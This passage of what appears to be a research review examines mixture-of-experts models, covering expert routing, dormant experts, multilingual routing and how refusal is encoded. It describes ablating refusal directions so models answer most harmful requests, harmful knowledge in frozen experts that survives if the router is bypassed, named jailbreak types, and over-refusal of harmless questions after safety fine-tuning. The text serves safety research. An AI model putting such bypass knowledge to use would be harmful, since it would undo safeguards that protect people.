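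On Qwen3-8B, however, the same change reduced forgetting only from 5.5 points to 5.1. Either mixing matters less in larger models or slicing the vector no longer removes much of the mixing. The correlation between N and forgetting also doesn't establish that N causes forgetting, though the comparison on the small model is some evidence that it does.

If Chen and colleagues are right, a model can get worse at an old task even when its routing stays the same, because the experts it still uses have got worse. Restoring the old routing would not repair this damage. This is consistent with the finding that swapping routers explains little of the forgetting in LLaVA. However, both groups added small experts to dense models, and the large experts that an MoE model acquires in pretraining may behave differently.

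### Why a neglected expert can stay neglected

An expert that has fallen out of use on some input can take a long time to return, even if training favours it. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, work out how long in a simplified model. Their router turns its scores into probabilities for all the experts, so every expert gets at least some training signal. With two experts, the probability p of the neglected one changes at the rate

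dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

where Δ measures how strongly the error gradient favours that expert. The p² makes small probabilities very slow to move. For the same Δ, an expert at 1% gains probability about 80 times more slowly than one at 10%. Climbing to 5% takes about 12 times as long from 0.1% as it does from 1%.

With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. The recovery time may grow only with the logarithm of 1/p if the experts with the most probability also have the least favourable gradients. In the simplified model, fixed experts can lose their probability permanently, but experts that keep training always end up with some, though perhaps very little and only after a long time.

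The usual load-balancing term in training does not rule out this kind of neglect. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends all chemistry questions to one and all law questions to the other. If there are equal numbers of each, the layer is perfectly balanced, yet each question reaches only one expert. If the law expert also contains useful information about chemistry, the balancing term does not push the router to send chemistry questions there.

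Many real routers offer even less chance of recovery than this theory does, because they get no direct training signal about unselected experts.

### Bringing dormant experts into use

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, argue that this kind of neglect causes factual errors in finished models. Common patterns dominate the training text, so routers learn to favor the experts that handle them. An expert that holds a rare fact may then score too low to run when a question requires that fact. Hu and colleagues call such experts dormant and try to bring them into use without further training.

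They begin by estimating how much each expert matters. They run the model on 1,000 tokens of general web text and pick out the 10% that it predicts worst, on the theory that these depend most on rare knowledge. For each expert, they take the difficult tokens on which the router did select it, remove the expert, and share its weight among the others. The expert's score is the average increase in error:

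CEI = average of (error without the expert − error with it)

CEI stands for Counterfactual Expert Impact. It differs from the router's score in what it measures and in when it applies. The router's score is a fresh guess about which experts suit the current token. CEI records what happened when the researchers removed the expert on other tokens, and it stays the same whatever the model is reading. When the model runs, Hu and colleagues combine the two:

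selection score = router's probability + 0.1 × CEI

after rescaling CEI to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. They also run more experts in layers that seem to matter most for difficult tokens and fewer in the rest, so the total stays about the same.

The bonus is large compared with the average router probability, which is less than 0.01 because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer. The expert with the highest CEI gains 0.1 on every token, more than ten times that average. The estimates used to set these bonuses are also based on little data. If the router selects eight of the 128 experts for each of 100 difficult tokens, each expert is selected about six times on average, and many must be selected less often. An expert that is never selected for a difficult token cannot get a CEI, so the method would miss the most neglected experts.

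Hu and colleagues tested the method on factual benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), and on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. The table gives accuracy or benchmark scores in percent, before and after the change.

| Model | Average of factual tests | TriviaQA | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.01 → 49.95 | 38.49 → 39.70 | 86.43 → 87.23 |
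| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.12 → 43.57 | 42.25 → 41.89 | 20.02 → 17.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.58 → 35.49 | 29.55 → 33.21 | 36.16 → 34.56 |

The average gain over the three models is 3.1 points, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite accounts for far more than a third of that. Most of its gain comes from two TruthfulQA measures, which rose by about 12 and 17 points, while its TriviaQA score fell slightly. Results are mixed on TriviaQA, which is the more direct test of whether a model can recall a fact. Hu and colleagues also chose the 0.1 multiplier using a separate part of TruthfulQA, which may favour that benchmark.

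In Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing only the choice of experts raised the factual average to 49.27, and changing only the number of experts per layer raised it to 48.42. So most of the improvement came from running different experts. The full method also beat the ordinary router on TruthfulQA even when the ordinary router could run 12 experts per token instead of eight, so extra computation does not explain the improvement.

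In one example, the original model named Lise Meitner as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize in Physics, and the modified model correctly named Marie Curie. Nobody had given the model new facts, so the correct answer must have depended on knowledge already in its weights. But the name was not necessarily stored in an expert that the router had not selected. The change affects every layer and every token, and it may only have changed which of two available answers the model gave.

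Hu and colleagues compared their method with choosing all experts at random, which lowered Qwen's factual average to 44.02. This shows that the router's choices are valuable, but not that CEI picks out experts with the missing facts. A good control for that would give the same bonuses to randomly chosen experts. The results still make it likely that the standard router sometimes leaves out a useful expert, but the gain of about two points for Qwen doesn't suggest that most factual errors arise this way.

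### Maths experts that other languages use less

A clearer case would be an expert that researchers know helps with one version of a question, but that the router gives little weight on another version, such as a translation. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through four MoE models in English and 12 other languages, and compared how much weight the routers gave each expert.

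Routing differed considerably between languages in the first and last layers. It was much more similar in the middle layers, at least for languages the models handled well. The models tended to understand a language better when its middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. Routing for Bambara, which the models barely understood, stayed far from English routing throughout.

This correlation might mean that similar routing helps, or only that a model that understands a text represents it similarly in any language. To find out, Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that the models selected much more often for English maths problems than for general English text. They then raised those experts' router scores in the middle layers while the models solved maths problems in other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they raised the scores of 22 experts, each by half the standard deviation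 of the router scores in its layer.

In the four-expert layer used earlier, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.7. Boosting expert 3 would raise its score from 1.4 to 1.75, so the layer would run it instead of expert 2. Boosting expert 1, which the layer already runs, would only increase its weight.

The researchers also tried the method on medical questions, using experts that the models favoured for English medical text. The table shows the average accuracy (%) across the non-English languages and the change in English accuracy.

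| Model | Maths, before → after | English maths | Medicine, before → after | English medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | −0.4 | 68.2 → 69.1 | +0.7 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | −2.4 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 → 71.5 | −0.4 | 63.8 → 64.5 | −0.9 |

The paper reports two different results for Bengali maths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy rises from 77.6% to 82.4% in the caption of the opening figure, but only to 79.6% in the full results table. The test has 250 questions, so the gain is either 12 or 5 more correct answers. Results in other languages varied widely. In the same model, accuracy rose 3.2 points in Swahili and fell 4.4 points in Thai, while in gpt-oss-20b it rose 9.6 points in Swahili.

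The averages moved in the same direction in all three models and on both subjects, which would not easily happen by chance alone. English hardly benefited, as one would expect if the models already used these experts well in English. Boosting experts just outside the middle layers made performance worse, and so did suppressing the experts that specialised in other languages. But Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the method separately for each model and subject, so part of these small gains may come from having picked the best settings.

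In one sense, the boosted experts held an ability that the models were failing to use on Bengali. The boost does not change any expert's weights or translate the question, and at the first boosted layer the experts receive the same input as before. So if accuracy rises, at least some of those experts must be able to do something useful with text that began as Bengali.

But the boost also changes the input to every later layer. Perhaps a few maths experts move the residual stream closer to the state that an English question would produce. The extra skill would then lie in shared later components that were already running and do better with this input. Giving more weight to experts that the router already selected could have the same effect.

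The results do not show which reading is correct, and both could be true at different layers. Researchers could test this by replacing the residual stream at a middle layer with its English counterpart, without changing the router. If the router then selected the maths experts and accuracy rose, the original problem would be in the router's input. If accuracy rose only when the researchers also forced those experts to run, the problem would be in the router itself.

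Either way, neglected experts explain only a small part of the gap between languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 95.2% of the English problems and 48.4% of the Swahili ones, so its gain of 3.2 points closed about 7% of that gap. Phi-3.5-MoE solved 4.0% of the Telugu problems before the boost and 4.4% after it. A maths expert cannot help much if earlier layers have failed to extract the question's meaning. There is also no sign that the models were ever better at Bengali maths and lost the skill through training, so the experiment concerns an ability that never fully carried over between languages.

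### What usage statistics say about importance

One simple way to look for neglected experts is to count how often each one runs. Developers already use such statistics to prune models, which saves memory by removing the experts that seem least important. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether these statistics predict the effect of removing an expert.

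They studied three models: OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At five layers in each model, they calculated four measures for each expert over a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 200 token positions for each combination of model, layer and measure. At each position, they ranked the router's selected experts by that measure, removed the highest-ranked one and recorded the change in the model's error on the next token. They then put it back and did the same with the lowest-ranked one.

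If a measure tracks importance, removing the expert with the highest value should do more harm than removing another expert. Engmann and colleagues express this difference in harm as Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of zero means the measure does not predict harm here, and a d around 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Measure | What it records | Range of d | Positive results |
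|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | How often the router selects the expert | −0.13 to 0.16 | 10 of 15 |
| Activation norm | How large its output is | −0.10 to 0.16 | 14 of 15 |
| Mean routing weight | How much weight it gets when selected | −0.10 to 0.13 | 8 of 15 |
| Activation standard deviation | How much its output varies | −0.10 to 0.22 | 12 of 15 |

None of the 60 results passed the researchers' criterion, which required two statistical tests to agree after correcting for the number of comparisons. Engmann and colleagues conclude that none of these measures reliably predicts which selected expert matters most for a given token. They describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 are positive in their tables, including all but one for activation norm. With only 200 positions per result, the tests could easily have missed a weak relationship. There is little sign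 of even a weak relationship for utilisation rate, the measure closest to the everyday idea of an "unused" expert.

As a check on the method, the researchers ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the specific token. This produced a d of 0.23 in OLMoE's last layer, which they treat as a real effect. Yet they dismissed a similar d of 0.22, for activation standard deviation in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, because a second test did not support it strongly enough. On that second test, the OLMoE result has a p-value of 0.019, which is also above the corrected threshold of 0.01. The contrast between the token's own routing weight and the general statistics is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

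Correlations from the same study help explain why routing is such a poor guide. In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights moved the residual stream further, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 at the five layers. The link between that movement and the model's final output was much weaker, with correlations of 0.08 at the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 at the others. An expert can write a lot into the stream without much effect on the answer, because other experts and later layers can compensate.

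OLMoE has a great deal of this redundancy. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight experts running for a token in a single layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, the average error rose by at most 0.083, or a drop of about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer it rose by 0.431, or a drop of about 35%. Even there, the median increase was below 0.02, but the worst-affected 5% of tokens had increases of at least 2.6.

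An expert's overall rate of use does not measure how much it matters where it runs. An expert that runs on one token in a thousand may be vital to that token, or it may be one of eight doing much the same job. A frequently used expert may also be easy to replace wherever it runs.

The audit also cannot show whether a dormant expert would improve the prediction for a token. It removes only experts that the router has selected, because removing an unselected expert cannot change that token's output. To test an unselected expert, a researcher would have to run it on the token and check whether the prediction improves. CEI measures only the harm from removing the expert on other tokens, where the router had selected it.

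## Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In an MoE model, this behaviour could arise in several ways. The router might send harmful requests to experts that produce refusals, while the experts that would have answered go unused. Training might instead have changed the outputs of the usual experts. Or attention and earlier layers might already have encoded the tendency to refuse in the residual stream, so that the experts in any one layer have little effect on it.

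### What a single expert does

Looking for "refusal experts" makes sense only if experts have recognisable jobs, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are narrow specialists. They first compared individual neurons in MoE and dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of code, they trained probes that could read only a few neurons. A probe often needed many neurons to detect the concept in a dense model, but one neuron in the best expert of an MoE model was often nearly enough. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better on this test than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

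The comparison somewhat favours MoE models, because Herbst and colleagues report the best result across all layers and experts, and OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer where a dense model has one network. The router has also partly sorted the tokens beforehand, since each probe receives only those sent to its expert.

They then labelled whole experts. To find the text on which an expert matters most, they ranked passages by

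gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

which is the router's weight for expert i times the length of the expert's output vector. This measures how far the expert moves the residual stream. A language model read the 20 highest-ranked passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to tell ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the flagged passages were correct with how many of the correct ones the model found.

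The labels are often very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

As a further check, the researchers wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", for example, a certain expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". The matching expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random selection. The labels therefore predict quite well when an expert runs, but the test is weaker evidence about what the expert does.

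*RouterInterp* starts from the router and reaches a different view. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For every expert in a layer, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

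If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices. If 20 features landed at random among 50 equally large clusters, they would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. Experts are thus more coherent than a random handful of features, but they cover many unrelated things. The exact distance from chance is uncertain, since clusters of unequal size would lower the chance figure. One cluster is also a strict standard for a specialist: an expert in medicine might well have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and diseases.

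Such mixtures are plausible because two topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The training term that rewards even use of the experts may also contribute. A document is mostly about one subject, so when a training batch contains few documents, even use requires spreading each subject over many experts.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues describe the passages where an expert's output is strongest, while *RouterInterp* covers everything that leads to the expert's selection. An expert could have its strongest output when closing LaTeX brackets and also be selected for many other tasks where its output is weaker.

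A label that describes an expert's strongest moments is apparently a poor guide to the rest of its work. *RouterInterp* applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to ordinary passages, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. This test was harder than the original balanced one, with 15 positive passages to 85 negative ones. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 here and 0.67 on the balanced test, so the original scores above 0.8 are less impressive than they look, and 0.31 is close to useless. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts have only one purpose.

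The same caution applies to "safety experts". Other researchers have changed whether a model refuses by switching off a small set of experts. *RouterInterp* points out that this shows those experts take part in refusing, but they may also do many other things.

### Where the refusal signal lies

The router seems to select experts mainly by what a text is about, rather than by whether the model refuses or complies. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARE* that routing differs less between refusing and complying with the same question than between different questions. If the router decided between refusing and complying, the two responses should use clearly different experts.

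Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for the refusal signal in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral-8x7B. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusal. To measure how much refusal depends on this direction, they removed it and counted how many harmful requests then received a substantive answer.

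They first did this with the output of a whole layer, which includes everything the residual stream has accumulated by that point. The models then answered between 66% and 94% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt (standing instructions before the user's message). Safety training had evidently left much of the ability to answer in place, although the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

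They then derived the direction from a single expert's output. This achieved 78% of the full-layer effect on average when they searched the model for a good location, and 54% when they used the same location as the full-layer version. The layer with the clearest overall signal is therefore not necessarily the one whose experts contain most of it. The 78% is for the best expert found in the search, so a typical expert has a smaller effect.

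These percentages do not show the large differences between models. They also include requests that the unaltered model would have answered anyway, about half of them for OLMoE. The table averages over three system prompt settings and adds figures that count only the additional answers.

| Model | Free location, as reported | Free, additional answers only | Fixed location, as reported | Fixed, additional answers only |
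|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75% | 74% | 46% | 45% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72% | 68% | 20% | −4% |
| OLMoE | 89% | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Average | 78% | 73% | 54% | 45% |

At the fixed location, one expert's output captures nearly the whole effect in OLMoE and none of it in Mixtral, so the average of 54% represents neither model. Mixtral did refuse less often in these runs, but it produced incoherent or evasive text instead.

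An expert's output can contain a strong signal that the expert did not produce, because every expert in a layer reads the same residual stream and may just pass on information that was already there. Marbut and colleagues computed each expert's output on every prompt, even when the router had not selected that expert, so an expert that never runs on harmful requests could still appear to carry a refusal signal.

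They also combined the directions from all the active experts in the layer. At the fixed location, this reached a reported 61% of the full-layer effect. The rest presumably comes from attention or from earlier layers, which also contain experts.

Safety instructions in the system prompt seem to move more of the refusal signal outside the layer's experts. At the fixed location, the expert-based directions achieved 76% of the full-layer effect without a system prompt and a little under half with one. Part of that drop occurs because the models answered more requests anyway when they had no safety instructions. Excluding those answers, the figure falls from about 56% to 42%. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals that come from instructions in the context, while the experts store refusals learned in training. This is plausible because researchers have found attention heads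 that trigger refusals in dense models. However, Marbut and colleagues did not measure attention's contribution separately.

### Routing frequency as a guide to refusal

Comparing how often each expert runs on harmful and harmless requests would be a much easier way to find the source of refusals. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, a few experts show an unusually large difference, running more often on harmful requests. Marbut and colleagues tested whether these experts give better refusal directions than experts randomly chosen from the rest.

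They did so only in gpt-oss-20b, where removing the direction made the model answer an average of 24% of the test requests, against 12% for random experts. The figures were 34% and 32% in OLMoE, and 12% and 19% in Mixtral, where the random experts did better. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the rank correlation between an expert's routing difference and the size of its effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Usage statistics were also a poor guide to an expert's importance in the audit by Engmann and colleagues.

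One problem is that the count includes only the top-ranked expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, that expert has 1.1 times the weight of the fourth-ranked one, so the count ignores three experts that contribute almost as much. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the routing differences were spread over more experts. Ignoring these experts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because gpt-oss-20b is the only model in which the count helped.

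The topic of the requests may matter more. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic as well as in whether the model should refuse them. If routing mainly follows topic, an expert that runs more often on harmful requests may just handle text about weapons or fraud. Marbut and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the experts identified by the count detect harm while other experts produce the refusal.

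Mixtral shows little sign of specialised safety experts. It has only eight large experts in each layer and runs two at a time, so each must handle a wide range of text. When only top-ranked experts count, its routing differences are spread much more evenly than those of the other two models. But when all selected experts count, OLMoE looks almost as even as Mixtral, so the contrast between few large experts and many small ones is weaker than it first appears.

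### A router trained to give safe answers

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately put safe behaviour in the router. Their system, SafeMoE, starts from Mistral-7B, a dense model without safety training. They trained 18 small LoRA experts on harmful answers, each on a different subject, such as cybercrime. They then froze these experts and trained only the routers, using 800 safe but informative answers. In each layer, the router selects two experts per token and gives them weights that add up to 1, so it can change the mix of harmful experts but cannot switch them all off.

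The share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 17.4% in the original model to 90.8%, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also rated how informative the safe answers were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 5.6 to 8.1.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran several comparisons that help explain why a mixture of harmful experts surprisingly produces safe answers. The comparisons used the four subjects that the router's training answers covered.

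| What the experts learned from | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (SafeMoE with four experts) | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| Fixed refusals | about 100% | 5.2 |
| Ordinary specialist text, such as medicine and finance | 16% | 2.0 |
| The same 800 safe answers as the router | 73.1% | 7.6 |

Training a router over random experts gives nearly the same safety score as SafeMoE, but the answers are useless. The safety score alone is therefore weak evidence that the router has learned to handle harmful knowledge well. The harmful experts mainly add content. The poor result for ordinary specialist text is harder to explain, and the text's subjects did not closely match those in the test. Hashemzadeh and colleagues argue that harmful text is easier to obtain than well-matched harmless text, not that it works better.

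The safety of the answers also depended on how often the router chose an expert. In a version that ran one expert at a time, 84% of the answers were safe when the router made a new choice for each token. When it chose once, at the end of the prompt, and kept that expert for the whole answer, the model went back to unsafe answers, even though the experts were the same. Having separate experts also mattered, since a single LoRA module trained on the harmful and safe answers together produced only 9.5% safe answers.

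SafeMoE is a rare case in which we know from the training method that the unused ability survived. Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained the experts to give harmful answers, then froze their weights while training the router to avoid such answers. They acknowledge that the harmful knowledge remains intact if someone bypasses the router, so they have not released the experts' weights.

### Safety training that changes the routes

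Ordinary safety training might produce something similar by accident. Liang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) using jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OLMoE to refuse such prompts, updating all of its weights. They then made the fine-tuned model process each prompt with the experts the original model had selected for that prompt, but let the router choose freely while the model wrote its answer.

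If fine-tuning had corrected the experts, the model should still refuse under the old routing. Liang and colleagues ran the same test on a model trained with their own method, RASA, which is meant to correct the experts directly. The table gives the share of harmless responses to three known types of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak type | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
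|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the original routes, the fully fine-tuned model kept only 27% of its improvement on FlipAttack, 49% on DeepInception and 41% on Persuasion. Liang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning makes a model safer largely by changing its routes, although they accept that it also partly repairs the experts. If so, part of the old tendency to comply remains in the model, and the new routes bypass it.

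The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. As with the router swaps in LLaVA, the router and the experts have adapted to each other, so restoring the old routes might disrupt any recently learned behaviour. RASA's stability does not rule this out, because its routes had moved only a fifth to a ninth as far from the original ones, so restoring them changed much less. A better control would be to force the fully fine-tuned model onto other routes that differ from its own as much as the original routes do, and check whether it still refuses.

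The change in routing was also fairly modest. Liang and colleagues identified "safety-critical" experts, which run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. After full fine-tuning, the router selected these experts 15% to 18% less often on jailbreak prompts, but still used them. The restored routes may affect refusal through many small changes across the layers, or through experts outside this group.

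RASA alternates between two steps. It first freezes the router and trains only the safety-critical experts, about 10% to 15% of those in each layer, to refuse jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request more like its plain version. Because both versions make the same underlying request, comparing them avoids some of the confusion between topic and refusal in the routing counts that Marbut and colleagues tested. A separate method, which scores experts by their estimated influence on the output, picked many of the same experts, with an overlap of 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.07 for random choices.

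RASA also caused fewer needless refusals than full fine-tuning. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 5% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. This rate rose to between 9% and 24% with RASA, and to between 50% and 97% with full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned model may therefore reach a near-perfect safety score partly by refusing too often.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the new refusals depended on the experts RASA had selected by restoring those experts' original weights in the RASA-trained OLMoE. The share of harmless responses fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. Much of this difference follows from the design, because RASA trains only the experts it selects, so restoring any other expert has no effect.

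In the more informative reverse test, Liang and colleagues copied only the retrained experts into the original model, which kept its old router, and the share of harmless responses rose from 0.10 to 0.74. Training can therefore put much of a refusal behaviour into a small set of experts. The developers' original safety training may not have done this, and results from Marbut and colleagues suggest that it left the behaviour more widely spread.

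## Fine-tuning on artificial tasks with known solutions

Dense models have no router, so researchers have to look in the activations for signs that a model is bypassing an ability. They also rarely know what a large model could do before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell a surviving ability from one that was never there. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this second problem by choosing which abilities to build into small models before fine-tuning them.

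Some of these models had no training at first. Tracr, a software library, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, and Jain and colleagues used it to make models that count a certain letter or find the fifth-largest letter in a string. They also trained models of about 3 million parameters from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar, each paired with a question such as how many times the letter a occurs in the last 40 positions. For a more realistic test, they trained models of 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

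### A count with one added to it

In one grammar experiment by Jain and colleagues, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about a and 0.1% were about b. The model learned to count a's perfectly but got 27% of the questions about b right. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about b alone.

They built a shortcut into the new data by giving every string exactly one more b than a. If a string has 10 a's and 11 b's, the model can get the answer, 11, by learning to count b's or by counting the a's as before and adding one. On a string with 10 a's and 14 b's, the first method gives 14 and the second gives 11, so such strings show which method the model has learned.

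If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, the shortcut is

g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when they can trace it to a few components, which tend to be in the later half of the model. The old computation f still runs, and g then changes its result. In expert selection shift, by contrast, the expert with the knowledge does not run at all.

An old ability is strongly relevant to a new task if some such g solves the task in general, and weakly relevant if g works only on the fine-tuning data. In the grammar experiments, Jain and colleagues varied relevance by changing how often b appeared in pretraining. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The columns marked "ordinary strings" use strings without the fixed difference between a's and b's.

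| Pretraining questions about b | Shortcut in fine-tuning data | a's, ordinary strings | b's, ordinary strings | b's, shortcut strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.1% | Always | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | Never | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | Always | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

In the second row, the model is right exactly when the shortcut works. The last row is more surprising, because that model could already count b's with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning. It largely stopped counting them when the shortcut held for all the training strings, but kept counting them perfectly when the shortcut held for only 80%.

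### Signs that the old count survives

In three of the four rows, the model has become much worse at counting a's. To find out whether the ability was still there, Jain and colleagues looked for neurons that the fine-tuned model would do better without. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss L by roughly

ΔL ≈ −θ · ∂L/∂θ

so if L is the loss on counting a's, the weights with the largest values of θ · ∂L/∂θ do the most harm to the old task. In models that had rarely seen questions about b and had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's. Accuracy on b's fell at the same time. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points.

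The search for these neurons uses the correct answers to the old task, so it can fit those answers to some extent. But choosing a dozen neurons to delete could hardly create a method for counting letters, so the rest of the network must still have had one.

The researchers also trained linear probes to read the number of a's from the residual stream after each of the model's six blocks. In most conditions, the probes did about as well at each layer as they did on the original model. Under the paper's formal definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer, so a successful probe is enough to show that the model has it. The pruning result also shows that later layers can still use the count, because the pruned model outputs the answer without a probe.

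Retraining gave more mixed results. Jain and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's and compared them with a model that had first learned to count b's but never a's. The comparison model took about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. The fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps when the old ability was strongly relevant, but took about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant, only a third fewer than the comparison model. Pruning found the clearest wrappers in the weakly relevant condition, so here the speed of relearning is weaker evidence than pruning that the ability survived.

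Another experiment was closer to a jailbreak. During pretraining, the model learned three tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with questions about any letter, and the other two only with questions about a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's when given the first token. The model could no longer count a's with that token, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining.

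### Plot twists in children's stories

The TinyStories models could write stories with certain features on request, including a plot twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in three ways to stop them writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had twists. For comparison, they gave the same retraining to a model whose pretraining stories had no twists. The table shows the share of generated stories with a twist, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, for the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates.

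| Earlier training | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without twist stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with foreshadowing relabelled as a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Same, with twists requested for stories that had none | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

With the twist stories left out, 44% of the model's stories still had a twist. The third method gives the fairest comparison because both models start at 12%. After 30 steps, the model that could once write twists reaches 56% and the other reaches 31%, but the other catches up by 3,000 steps.

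Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is nine stories against five. The models' prediction error on real twist stories is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison model never reached.

### When fine-tuning does real damage

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model learned in pretraining. Their results limit this conclusion, most importantly by showing that it depends on the learning rate. When they fine-tuned the compiled letter counter without a shortcut at a rate of 0.001, it reached only 27% accuracy at counting b's. At 0.01 it reached 99%, but it still attended to the a's as well, and gentle retraining could restore the old ability. At 0.1 it counted b's perfectly, but the same kind of retraining no longer restored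 the old ability.

No single learning rate is safe for every ability. The compiled model that finds the fifth-largest letter first sorts the letters and then reads off the one in fifth place. Fine-tuning trained it to find a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the second step. At a rate of 0.0001, the sorting stayed intact and the model reached 91% accuracy on the new task. At 0.001 and 0.01, training distorted the sorting, and accuracy was 29% and 53%, respectively. The letter counter's old ability had remained recoverable after training at 0.01.

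Probes had trouble reading the old count only when the ability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested. Deleting one weight from the compiled counter had a large effect only when the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut, so without a shortcut there may be no wrapper to remove.

A model may reuse an old ability when that is easy, but it can still learn something new when it has no such option. When Jain and colleagues left out the shortcut, fine-tuning raised accuracy on b's from 27% to 99.8%. Even so, according to *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), studies that find wrappers have made researchers pessimistic about whether fine-tuning can teach fundamentally new abilities.

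### Old circuits in fine-tuned models

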